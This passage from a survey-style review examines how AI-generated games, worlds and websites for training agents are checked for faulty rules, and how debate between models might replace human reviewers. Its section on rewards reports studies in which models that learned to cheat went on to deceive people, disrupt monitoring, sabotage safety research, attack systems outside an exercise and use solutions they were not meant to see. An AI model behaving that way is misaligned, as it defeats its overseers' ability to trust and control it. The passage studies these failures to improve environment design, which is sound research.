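The program then played four rounds against a copy of itself, arranged so that all four outcomes occurred. This test caught missing definitions, most often ones needed to calculate the payoffs. Prolog had loaded these incomplete programs without reporting an error because it looks for a definition only when the running program calls it.

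Finally, software compared the payoffs with the true ones, which caught programs that ran without errors but used the wrong numbers. When a description gave no numbers, the software checked the order of the payoffs instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator must have the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

| Descriptions and model | Loaded | Also ran | Also had the right payoffs |
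|---|---|---|---|
| With numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 88% | 86% |
| With numbers, GPT-4o | 100% | 90% | 86% |
| Without numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 79% | 67% |
| Without numbers, GPT-4o | 100% | 91% | 68% |

When the model only had to copy numbers, playing the game exposed most of the faulty programs, and the last check removed two to four percentage points more. When the model had to choose the numbers, the last check removed 12 points for Claude and 23 for GPT-4o. These models are old, so their error rates are out of date.

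The worst results were for matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the descriptions gave no numbers, only 34% of Claude's programs and 30% of GPT-4o's had suitable payoffs. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may be the cause, because some state who wins but not that the other player loses. A program that failed the check may therefore have been a reasonable interpretation of an incomplete description. The check could reject it only because the researchers knew which game they meant to describe.

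## New games and worlds invented by a model

When a model invents a game, the only rulebook is the one the model writes. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, invent 1,000 two-player games. Automated filters removed all but 126, and the researchers checked ten of those by hand. The resulting collection, gg-bench, tests how well language models reason in games they can't have memorised.

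### From a prompt to a tested game

For each game, o1 received three prompts. In the first, it was told to write the rulebook of a new turn-based game to play in a text window. The game had to be easy to code, end quickly, have no draws and let a skilled player consistently beat an unskilled one. It also had to be unlike Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe and chess. In the second, o1 was given the rulebook and told to write a Python program, including a function that lists the legal moves. In the third, it was told to explain briefly which number stands for which move, since players enter their moves as numbers.

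The second prompt, as printed, mistakenly specifies a reward of −10 for a valid move, which would punish normal play. The worked example in the same prompt, a complete tic-tac-toe program, correctly gives −10 for an invalid move. o1 seems to have followed the example, since the games that the researchers checked worked properly.

Verma and colleagues then applied four filters:

1. A text search removed games whose set of actions involved a power, because some games, such as word games, have far too many possible moves.
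2. Software started each program and had random players choose from the moves that the program listed as legal. Any game that crashed was out.
3. GPT-4o-mini played each game. Games that ran past 100 moves or 90 minutes were out, because in early trials faulty win conditions had often produced games that never ended.
4. Reinforcement-learning players practised each game against themselves, and software saved four versions of the player along the way. A game stayed only if one version beat another in more than 80% of their matches. The losing version became the opponent for the language models.

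The purpose of the fourth filter is to show that skill matters and that a good player can beat the opponent. It is weaker than it looks. As the paper describes it, each pair of versions plays six matches, so one version needs at least five wins. In a game of pure coin-tossing, the chance that neither player wins five or more is 50/64. Four versions make six pairs, so the game passes with probability

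1 − (50/64)⁶ ≈ 0.77

A game with no skill in it at all would pass about three times in four, unless further matches followed.

### The games that survive

o1 wrote all 1,000 games for $1,162, or about nine dollars per survivor. When GPT-4o wrote the games instead, only 10 out of 1,000 survived. Eight of those were close variants of tic-tac-toe, which the first prompt had ruled out and the second had supplied as a working example. A copied program is likely to run, end and reward skill, so the filters favour it over an original game with a bug.

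The filters also changed the mix of game types among o1's games. Models sorted the games by type, and multiplying the reported shares by the totals gives a rough survival rate for each type.

| Type of game | Share of the 1,000 | Share of the 126 | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 3.5% | 14.6% | about 50% |
| Number | 20.3% | 36.7% | 23% |
| Chance | 6.9% | 11.7% | 21% |
| Board | 33.2% | 27.6% | 10% |
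| Combat | 31.1% | 9.4% | 4% |

A number game was about six times as likely to survive as a combat game. Verma and colleagues suspect that winning and losing conditions are harder to describe and implement in combat games. They don't report which filter removed which games, so some may have failed for other reasons, such as allowing two careful players to keep healing forever. Whatever the reasons, the filters favor games that are easy to verify. Someone who wanted combat games would have to generate about 26 for each one that survived, and someone who didn't check the mix of surviving games would end up with a lot of number games.

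### Ten games out of 126

For the human check, Verma and colleagues picked ten of the 126 games at random, annotated the rulebooks, read the code and played the games. All ten programs matched their rulebooks. The only oddity was in Divide and Conquer, a game where players take turns dividing a shared number by a prime factor. Its program contains a fixed list of primes up to 50, so it could fail if the shared number were very large.

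Ten out of ten is good news, but it leaves a wide range of possible error rates. If a share p of the games is faulty, ten random games are all sound with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, up to about 26% of the games could be faulty. The exact calculation, for ten draws from a pool of only 126, gives an upper limit of 31 faulty games. Lowering the limit below 5% would take 43 clean games in a row.

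These figures also assume that the reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 52%.

Faulty games would also distort the benchmark's results. A language model chooses its moves by reading the rulebook, while its opponent learned from the code. Where the code differs from the rulebook, only the opponent has learned the rules that the game actually follows. GPT-4o won about 9% of its games and o1 about 36%, and such mismatches would tend to lower both figures.

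Having a person play every game need not take long. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 build simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games. After automated tests, a person played each game and told the model what to change, for an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each. At that pace, checking all of gg-bench would take around 20 hours. Some of the requested changes were improvements rather than repairs, though, and the person could compare each game with an original.

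Comparing a game's full rulebook with its code can still miss errors. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 betting games with a program that combines ready-made pieces, each with its own rule text. The researchers and eight language models compared every rulebook with the code. In 34 games, the rulebook omitted or misstated a detail, such as whether a prize card is random. The reviewers found no error in the code, but later checks found one that had affected about 1% of matches.

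In one of those later checks, a model from a different family writes each game again from the rulebook alone, and software compares the new version with the original. To test this, Shadarevian and colleagues planted rule changes in the code of ten games, such as removing a legal move or charging a cost one step late. The comparison caught 66 of 68 harmful changes and flagged no harmless ones. On the 50 benchmark games it raised 82 flags. Most came from mistakes in the new version, so a person has to judge each flag, but that is much less work than reading 50 games. The same comparison would suit gg-bench, because every game there has both a rulebook and a program.

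### Faithful code for a faulty game

Comparing a game's code with its rulebook won't reveal that the game is badly designed. In Reach 27, one of the 126 surviving games, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 27 wins. The first player can always win by adding 7, then bringing the total to 17 on their second turn and 27 on their third. Mathematicians treat such games as versions of Nim, and the prompt had excluded Nim.

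In Palindrome Duel, players take turns adding an X or an O to either end of a row. Anyone who forms a palindrome of three or more symbols loses, and reaching eleven symbols without one wins. The paper's summary leaves unclear whether the rule applies to any stretch of the row or only to the whole row.

If the palindrome rule applies to any stretch of the row, nobody can reach eleven symbols. Players can avoid three-symbol palindromes only if symbols two places apart differ, so the row has to follow the pattern XXOOXXOO. That pattern contains XOOX or OXXO by the fifth symbol at the latest. If the rule applies only to the whole row, a player can always avoid a palindrome by making the two ends different. The row then reaches eleven whenever both players are careful, and the first player adds the eleventh symbol because they add every odd-numbered one.

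A program could implement either version correctly and still leave careful players with nothing to decide. The fourth filter might not remove such a game, because some imperfect players make fewer mistakes than others. A person could find the problem by asking how a good player would play, which is a different task from checking that the code matches the text.

### From a theme to a world

AutoEnv, a system by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a theme of a few sentences, such as escaping from a dream. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the prose description and the structured file mentioned earlier. The coding agents write the environment, a level generator, and a validator that checks levels and estimates the highest possible score. They run the code and repair errors for up to 40 rounds.

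Each environment must then pass three checks. First, it must get through the brief trial run without crashing. Second, the generator produces up to 15 levels, and at least one must satisfy the validator. Third, two language models of different strength play the levels, and the environment fails if the weaker one consistently scores higher.

| Themes | Started | Ran | Produced valid levels | Passed the model comparison |
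|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without human review | 75 | 66 | 64 | 45 |
| With human review | 25 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 87 | 65 |

From the 65 that passed, Zhang and colleagues selected 36 with varied rules and a useful level of difficulty.

The second check removed only three environments, perhaps partly because the agents that write the game also write its validator, so a misunderstanding can end up in both. The published validator for Connect Four has a function for confirming that the player has enough steps left to win. It checks only that the game isn't over and that at least one step remains, although winning from an empty board takes four disks.

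### When the weaker model scores higher

Zhang and colleagues compared a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.1. They reason that if the weaker model keeps winning, the rewards must be close to random. This check removed 22 environments, more than the other two combined.

A sound environment can fail this check. Suppose a designer builds a maze where all the signs point the wrong way, to test whether an agent learns to distrust them. The stronger model reads the signs carefully and follows them into dead ends, while the weaker model ignores them, wanders and sometimes finds the exit. The check discards the maze because the weaker model does better, even though the rules work as the designer intended.

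A faulty environment can pass just as easily. If the key room no longer requires the key, a model still has to choose sensible actions in the right order to reach the prize. The stronger model will probably do so more often, so the scores would look normal.

Something similar seems to have happened in InterDimension, a published environment in which the agent trades goods and currencies between dimensions. GPT-5 scored 139% of the validator's estimated maximum. The reward for profit adds up every gain but never subtracts a loss. An agent that gains 10 and then loses 10, twenty times over, ends with no profit but collects reward for gains of 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to a cautious estimate of the maximum, not a bug. That explains how a score can exceed 100%, but the game's stated objective is to maximise total profit, and the reward can rise without any profit.

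Comparing models can't expose this kind of loophole. In the published results for InterDimension, DeepSeek scored 22% and GPT-4o-mini scored 13%, so the stronger model did better, as expected. A loophole that takes skill to find may even help an environment pass the comparison, because the stronger model is more likely to find it.

The two models don't always rank in the same order either. In the full evaluation, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, beat DeepSeek in two of the 36 environments that had passed. It won by 41% to 24% in one about completing patterns and by much less in the other. Chance may explain both results, since the check rejects an environment only if the weaker model leads consistently.

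### References that the system makes for itself

Software can test an invented rule more directly if the game is small enough. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles in which an agent draws a path across a grid and must discover a hidden rule about which paths are valid. The system writes two separate programs from the same description of a rule, runs both on every possible path on a set of test boards, and compares their results. This catches coding errors that random play might miss. But if the description omits something, both programs will probably omit it too.

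The system also removes the rule and checks that more paths become valid. A rule is pointless if removing it changes nothing, as with the ending in AutoEnv's dream world that can never occur. Later, a model that hasn't seen the rule plays the game, and the system rejects rules that models can't work out.

Ning and colleagues report that 5 of 42 candidate rules failed, most often because models couldn't learn them. An unlearnable rule may be badly designed, but it may also be hard, so this check has the same weakness as AutoEnv's model comparison. The filters removed 97% of levels, usually because random play could solve them or because they had too many solutions. People who didn't know the rules also played the validation and test games, and each level was solved by at least one person, which is good evidence that the puzzles are feasible.

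Two other systems create something to check against, either before the environment or alongside it. *AutoGym* (2026) describes writing the valid solutions and success checks first, then building the environment around them. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent writes a game, a scripted player, a program that judges success, and a second copy of the rules for testing the player and the judge. The system also has the player pursue the wrong target and confirms that the judge rejects the attempt, because otherwise a judge that accepted everything would appear to make no mistakes.

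### Human review of the theme

In AutoEnv, people contributed most directly before any code was written. A reviewer read 25 of the model-written themes and listed ambiguities, contradictions and missing details, and the model rewrote each theme accordingly. Of the reviewed themes, 80% led to an environment that passed all three checks, compared with 60% of the others. Environments from reviewed themes also cost less, at $3.48 each instead of $4.33.

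Zhang and colleagues credit the review with removing inconsistent rules. This is plausible, but the sample is small. If review made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear slightly less than 10% of the time. The comparison also counts how many environments passed the automated checks, but nobody counted how many had the rules their authors wanted.

The published example shows that the review adds useful detail but can leave contradictions. The original dream theme was one short paragraph that mentioned "weird physics" without explaining it. The revised version specifies the actions, the reward and the effect of each kind of room. But it says that only the starting room varies between episodes, and later that the key appears in a random room each time, so a coding agent has to choose which rule to follow. If it always puts the key in the same room, the agent playing the game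 can memorise the location instead of searching for it.

### Worlds in which poison heals

Some AutoEnv worlds deliberately reverse familiar meanings. In one example, poison heals. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) also uses counterintuitive rules, and in one of its games stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. Such rules test whether an agent learns from what happens or relies on prior assumptions.

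They also make errors much harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues took three environments with ordinary meanings and reversed only what the agent saw. In a simple maze, the program swapped the symbols for walls and open squares but left the legend unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the swap after walking through a supposed wall, but it never reached the treasure within 40 steps. In a picture-completion task with reversed colour values, it didn't notice the change. Its scores fell by about 69% across the three environments.

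A reviewer who received that maze without an explanation would reasonably report the legend as a bug, because a programmer who mixed up the two symbols by accident would produce the same program.

A written note of what is intended would help reviewers, but it has to be specific. The instructions for one reversed AutoEnv world warn the agent that symbols may not show how the squares behave. A reviewer can tell from this that some symbols are deliberately misleading, but not which ones, and so could miss a real mistake.

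Zhang and colleagues label each environment, but their lists are not fully consistent. In one list, the dream world, a weather-control game and an underground city have ordinary meanings, while in another all three are marked as counterintuitive or inverted. The two categories may differ slightly. Still, a reviewer with only these lists couldn't tell whether it is a mistake when a red door leads where the blue one should.

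## Synthetic websites and tool worlds used to train agents

Simulated websites are easier to judge than worlds with unfamiliar rules, such as poison that heals, because people already know what a shop or a bank is supposed to do. If a button labelled "Add to cart" leaves the cart empty, a reviewer can recognize the defect without asking the designer. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, researchers had models generate 500 websites for training agents and then measured their defects. The average site had 12.4 defects, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

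The sites cover shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Each has 15 to 30 pages, a database and about 14 tasks. Each task has an instruction and a completion check, a condition that the software tests, such as whether an order has been placed. Following a link or typing in a box runs fixed code. When an action such as placing an order should make a lasting change, a language model proposes the change to the database. Software accepts the change only if it stays within permitted fields and breaks none of the site's stated conditions.

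### A shop that can't sell a mouse

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The generated pages looked normal, but the shop had no working route to the cart. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed what the agent saw but put nothing in the cart. The completion check required an order marked "placed", but no button on the site could give an order that status.

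The researchers sorted such defects into four kinds:

| Kind of defect | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Pages, links or required elements are missing | The checkout link leads to a missing page |
| Semantic | Content is invalid or implausible | A price reads "TBD" |
| Consistency | Two parts of the site disagree | A product costs $49 in one place and $59 in another |
| Feasibility | The steps needed for a task are missing or blocked | The "Add to cart" button can't be clicked |

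Semantic and structural defects were the most common. Feasibility defects were rarer but most likely to block a task. This result is partly due to the method, because when several defects blocked the same task, the researchers blamed the feasibility defect first.

A later experiment avoids this problem by putting defects back into repaired sites, one type at a time, and training an agent on each version. Missing submit buttons, unreachable forms and completion checks that were impossible to pass reduced the agent's success most. Many semantic defects made little difference, so the number of defects on a site is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

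### What counted as feasible

Software counted a task as feasible if it found a sequence of actions that satisfied the completion check. It tried every available action from the starting page, then every action from each new state, up to 40 steps.

A successful search proves that an agent can satisfy the check, but the check may not match the instruction. If the check for the mouse task only requires a placed order, an agent could earn the reward by buying a keyboard for $200, and the task would still count as feasible.

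The repair process used the same search, so the researchers tested the results in two other ways. A second search program, written separately, found 92.9% of tasks feasible on the repaired sites, compared with 94.8% for the original. The researchers also replayed a sample of 240 tasks themselves and found 91.7% feasible. These figures are close enough to rule out a large error in the original search, but neither search program compares a task's completion check with its instruction.

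### Checking and repairing the sites

The repair process combines fixed code with four copies of GPT-4, each instructed to look for different problems:

1. Fixed code looks for unreachable pages, links to missing pages, values of the wrong type and references to database fields that don't exist.
2. The four models check page structure, content, consistency and feasibility. The feasibility model writes out the steps for each task and checks that the necessary pages, forms and buttons exist and work.
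3. When one model finds a defect, the system asks the models whose areas it could affect to look again. A broken link, for example, sends the feasibility model back to the tasks that use it.
4. Software merges duplicate reports and accepts a defect if the models are confident about it or if it is severe.
5. The system repairs the accepted defects, starting with any that other repairs depend on, then rechecks the affected pages and tasks.

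Three rounds reduced the average number of defects from 12.4 to 4.2 and raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%. Further rounds added little. The researchers compared the finished sites with those from four simpler methods and with the unchecked originals.

| Method | Defects per site | Defects that block a task | Feasible tasks | Human success | Invalid database updates | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
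| No check | 12.4 | 4.9 | 48.6% | 36.9% | 18.7% | – |
| Fixed rules | 9.8 | 4.1 | 53.2% | 27.2% | 14.6% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 verifier | 6.2 | 2.7 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 9.8% | 12 |
| Five GPT-4 answers, majority vote | 5.8 | 2.1 | 79.6% | 69.1% | 7.2% | 35 |
| AutoGen, a general multi-agent framework | 5.1 | 1.6 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 5.5% | 28 |
| The researchers' method | 3.3 | 0.7 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 2.8% | 18 |

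Asking GPT-4 for five answers instead of one raised feasibility by nine points but took almost three times as long. The four specialised models did better in about half the time. Even a reduced version of the researchers' method, which used about as much text as the single verifier, reached 87.4%. Giving each model a different job therefore helped more than repeating the same question, perhaps because one model's answers tend to share errors.

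The researchers also checked 80 of the original sites by hand and labelled 1,286 defects, about 16 per site. Fixed rules found only 39.4% of these defects, though 96.1% of their reports were correct. The full method found 87.2%, and 91.5% of its reports were correct. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model would probably find more.

### Why people did worse after the fixed checks

Fixed rules raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 53.2%, but human success fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. The researchers say only that fixed rules miss workflow defects and can reduce human success. But missing a defect leaves the site unchanged, so it can't explain a drop.

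The repairs don't seem to have made more tasks impossible. When the researchers replayed tasks themselves, the share they could complete rose from 44.8% on the original sites to 49.6% after repairs made with fixed rules. But a first-time user has to find the route, and a repair can make that harder. For example, connecting a stray page to the menu might pass the software's check but send visitors to the wrong place. In the hand-checked sample, 28% of the repairs made with fixed rules either failed to remove the defect or created another serious one, a higher share than with any other method.

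The drop could also be due to chance. The appendix describes the researchers' own replays, but the paper doesn't report who produced the "human success" figures, how many people took part or which tasks they attempted. In the AutoGen row, people completed 89.2% of tasks, although the search found only 88.7% feasible. The search may have missed some routes, or the people may have tried a different sample of tasks.

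Without those details, the human column is weak evidence about any one method. It is still a useful reminder that a site can have a route most people wouldn't find, and that software that tries every button won't detect problems such as a confusing menu.

### Failures the agent did not cause

The researchers used the sites to train small agents, with fewer than 10 million parameters, by reinforcement learning. With their values filled in, the reward at each step was:

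reward = completion + 0.5 × gain in progress − 0.2 × rejected update − 0.01

*Completion* is 1 when the agent satisfies the check and 0 otherwise. *Progress* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many of the task's intermediate conditions the agent has met. *Rejected update* is 1 if the software rejects a change to the database. The final 0.01 is a penalty for every step.

The mouse task has five intermediate conditions: visiting the product page, finding a price under $30, putting the mouse in the cart, completing the checkout form and placing the order. Suppose they count equally. On the repaired site, an agent that buys the mouse in ten steps receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 − 0.10 = 1.40. On the original site, an agent might meet the first condition and then spend the rest of its 40 steps trying to put the mouse in the cart, for a reward of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.40 = −0.30. An agent that opens the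 product page and scrolls until it runs out of steps receives the same reward.

Training on the broken site therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer shopping to scrolling. Most failures of agents trained on unrepaired sites came from impossible tasks and faulty database updates. On repaired sites, the remaining failures were mostly the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong button or forgetting a step.

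With the full repair process, agents completed 58.7% of tasks on new synthetic sites. When the researchers removed the feasibility model, 75.6% of tasks were still feasible, but the agents' success rate fell to 38.5%. Removing the checks on database updates hardly affected feasibility, at 93.9%, but lowered the success rate to 48.1%. A site where every task is feasible can still train an agent badly if its database sometimes records the wrong result.

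Benchmarks built by other teams provide better evidence, since their scoring doesn't depend on the generated sites. Training on repaired sites instead of the originals raised success from 29.6% to 43.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 38.9% to 55.4% on MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks. On part of WebArena, which uses more realistic websites, success rose from 12.4% to 18.6%. Part of each gain came from the progress reward. When agents trained on the repaired sites were rewarded only for completing tasks, the three scores were 37.2%, 48.5% and 14.7%.

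### Rewards the agent did not earn

A faulty environment can also reward an agent for the wrong behaviour. On the original mouse site, a reward based on visible changes would give the agent credit for clicking "Add to cart" even though the cart stayed empty. The researchers tested such a reward and found that it gave high scores to many failed attempts. Using a model to score progress from the rendered page worked better, but its scores were also too high when the page looked right and the database was wrong.

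Researchers usually call the resulting behaviour reward hacking, which means much the same as specification gaming. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat in training changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The Anthropic team first taught models about certain loopholes, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents, such as blog posts. It then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the loopholes worked. Finally, it tested the models on unrelated questions and tasks.

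*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises results showing that models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. The invented documents alone did not have this effect, so the later training seems to have caused it. Further training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, worked better. It limits the wider damage from a loophole but leaves the loophole in the environment.

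Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models and programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most settings. The wider effect was much less consistent, and some models changed very little. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 12.8% of the time on average, mainly because of a 65% rate on a single test about framing a colleague.

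A larger Anthropic experiment showed the effect more clearly. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated security tests it attacked systems outside the exercise to get a better score, which it never did before this training. But when a test had no obvious grader, the model appeared well behaved. The researchers deliberately used bad environments, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is in ordinary training. It does suggest that testing the finished agent is an unreliable way to find out whether its environments had loopholes.

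Telling agents not to cheat doesn't solve the problem either. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated on a task in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not reward hack" reduced this to 70%, while asking for methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95%. In 2026, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at coding tasks. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The tasks could be solved, but the agent had access to solutions it wasn't supposed to see.

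Impossible tasks may encourage cheating too. Anthropic found in 2026 that when a security exercise had no solution within its permitted scope, models often acted outside that scope. Besides wasting training time, the missing checkout button in the mouse shop could therefore lead a capable enough agent to look for another way to mark the order as placed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added an automated monitor. Most training has resumed, but some environments remain paused "until they can be manually reviewed".

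### Software first, then people

In *GroundAct* (2025, revised 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues also used software checks followed by human review, but people reviewed every scenario that passed the software checks. Models generated 2,100 text-based scenarios set in laboratories, offices and other places, with tasks that depend on facts the instruction doesn't mention. For example, an agent told to clear a workbench has to notice that a 50-kilogram cable spool is too heavy for it to move and ask another agent to help. The scenarios are mainly a test, but the researchers also used the environment to train small models.

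Code with fixed rules corrected 87.6% of the errors it detected. The most common error was a reference to an object that didn't exist under that name. The code substituted the existing object whose name was closest in meaning, which made the reference valid but could have changed the task. Other common errors were objects in impossible arrangements, and tools that didn't match the actions they were supposed to allow. The researchers discarded the scenarios that the code couldn't repair, which left 1,804 for people to review.

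Five graduate students and researchers in robotics and related fields reviewed the scenarios after four hours of training. Two reviewers read each scenario and judged whether the instruction was clear, the necessary actions were physically possible and the task could be solved within 25 steps. Each review took three to four minutes, for a total of about 210 hours. At $20 an hour, the reviewing cost about $4,200, or less than three dollars for each scenario in the final collection.

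People accepted 1,518 scenarios and rejected 286, about one in six. Based on the reported percentages, roughly 106 of the rejected scenarios had unclear instructions, 90 had no solution and 64 were physically inconsistent. One rejected instruction was to clean everything in the room, with no way to tell when the job was finished. People rejected complicated tasks most often, accepting 76.4% of those that combined tools, physical limits and cooperation, compared with 91.2% of the simplest commands.

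After the human review, an agent with complete knowledge of each scenario tried to solve it in the simulator. The researchers removed the 18 scenarios that it failed to solve in three attempts. If this test had come first, it would probably have caught many of the 90 tasks that reviewers rejected as unsolvable, so those rejections are weak evidence that people were needed. The rejections for unclear instructions are better evidence, because an agent that already knows the conditions for success can complete a task without understanding the request.

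The reviewers may have agreed less than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, but they also report that reviewers disagreed about 204 scenarios (11.3%). With 84.1% of scenarios accepted, that much disagreement would give a kappa of at most about 0.67 for the final decision. The paper reports the most agreement on whether an instruction was clear (0.88) and the least on whether a task had a solution (0.79), which a simulator can help to answer.

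### Writing the answer before the world

In GroundAct, people and software had to work out afterwards whether a task could be solved. In Amazon's *AutoGym*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead starts by writing a blueprint that contains a route to the solution, the information needed to follow it and the criteria for success. The system then builds an environment that contains this information.

In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". In the blueprint, the agent answers by selecting the manager's metals suppliers in that region, calculating the share of deliveries that arrived on time, and comparing it with the required share in a table of company policies. The blueprint also includes traps, such as an 85% target that applies to something else and search results that continue on a second page.

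Once the tables exist, software follows the route through them to calculate the answer. In this case, 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, so the suppliers missed the 90% target. Calculating from the finished tables is a sensible precaution, because the model may have planned for numbers that the tables don't contain. A further check looks for other equally reasonable answers.

That last check is hard to get right. Twelve deliveries in the example are labelled "Precision Metals", a retired name for the product category, and the scoring rules penalise an agent for including them. But a manager who wants to know how metals suppliers are doing might well want those deliveries counted. Including them would give a rate between 72% and 83%, depending on how many of the twelve were on time. The conclusion would be the same, but the scoring rules accept only rates within one point of 81.25%.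 Writing the answer first guarantees that there is a way to reach it, but not that the person asking would consider it right.

The Amazon researchers generated 350 office tasks in a harder setting and 350 in an easier one. After three rounds of repair, they kept 280 and 297. The repairs changed how difficult the harder set appeared to be:

| Difficulty for Claude Opus 4.6 | Before repair (350 tasks) | After repair (280 tasks) |
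|---|---|---|
| Hard | 57% | 39% |
| Medium | 13% | 10% |
| Easy | 30% | 51% |

The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143, even though the total number of tasks fell. At least 38 tasks therefore became easy after repair, which suggests that much of the original difficulty came from defects.

*AutoGym* also uses a scoring process that is designed to avoid penalising agents for such defects. One model judges how the agent worked, another compares its answer with the expected one, and a third decides whether the agent, the environment or an ambiguous question caused a failure. This could prevent some of the harm seen on the synthetic websites, but only if the judges can recognise a broken environment.

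People still inspected every office task that the researchers kept. They checked that the agent could reach the answer, that no trap blocked every route and that the scoring criteria matched the task. The researchers don't report how many tasks failed. They estimate that a generated task costs $2 to $5, excluding the human inspection, compared with $500 to $1,000 for one written by an expert.

For a separate set of 92 tasks about dates and schedules, people inspected only the ten that were not easy for Claude Opus 4.6. This saves a lot of work, because a task is feasible if a strong model reliably gets the expected answer. But this method can still miss mistakes that the solver shares with the model that wrote the task.

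One of the printed office tasks contains an error that none of these checks caught. A school psychologist asks which elementary schools are falling short of an 85% target for completing student evaluations on time, and by how much. The table lists Lincoln Heights Elementary as completing 20 of 24 evaluations on time, a rate of 84.6%, but the correct rate is 83.3%. Based on the printed percentage, the answer key gives a shortfall of 0.4 points and allows an error of half a point. An agent that calculates the rate correctly reports 1.7 points and is marked wrong.

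## Debate between models as a substitute for a human reader

A single model can be a poor judge of another model's rules. In the planning experiment by Rosa and colleagues, the critic's verdicts on 24 files matched the researchers' barely more often than chance. Debate is meant to improve verdicts by having models argue first. Researchers use "debate" for two different schemes, only one of which replaces the human reader.

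### Who decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of debate that keeps a human judge. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for finding flaws in the other's answer. The scheme is meant to let people supervise work that they couldn't check unaided. It depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

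One theoretical example of debate suits environment rules well. If two models disagree about the state of a simulation after 1,000 steps, one states what it thinks the state was at step 500, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single transition, which a person can check against the rules. This works only for simulations without randomness, and it can't reveal that the rules themselves are wrong.

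Irving and colleagues expected that people would not have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. People would read fewer debates, but their verdicts would still be the standard for the model's.

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A vote or another model then determines the final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of this kind, excluding any in which people joined the debate. The studies contained 151 designs, of which 38% had a judge and only 6% had an agent that checked facts or tested outputs. In 82% of the designs, at least some of the debates used the same underlying model for every agent.

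### A debate over one rule

Suppose a designer asks for a room in which "the agent needs the key to open the door", and a model writes this:

```
if action == "unlock":
    state["door_locked"] = False
```

A debate over the rule could go as follows:

1. One model claims that the rule is faithful, because the door starts locked and the unlock action opens it.
2. A critic offers a counterexample. From the start, the agent unlocks the door, goes through it and takes the prize, and it scores 1 without touching the key.
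3. The defender replies that any sensible agent would pick up the key first.
4. The judge has software run the three actions. The score is 1, so the judge rejects the rule.

The defender's reply is irrelevant but sounds reasonable, so a judge that only read the arguments might accept it. Running the actions also protects the defender from false criticism. If the critic had said that the agent could take the prize from outside the closet, the run would have shown that it couldn't.

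The earlier request, "The agent unlocks the door and takes the prize," accidentally left out the key. Under that request, the same three actions still score 1, but they no longer prove that the rule is wrong. The critic can argue that a key in the room is presumably there for a reason, and the defender can answer that the request doesn't mention one. The debate raises the right question, which is whether the agent should have to use the key, but a judge model would have to guess because only the designer can answer it.

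*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models with the same order of solution, critique, reply and verdict, with a model as judge. In the planning system by Liu and colleagues, models debate repairs only when no planner finds a plan, so they may never debate rules that are too loose.

### Replacing the human judge

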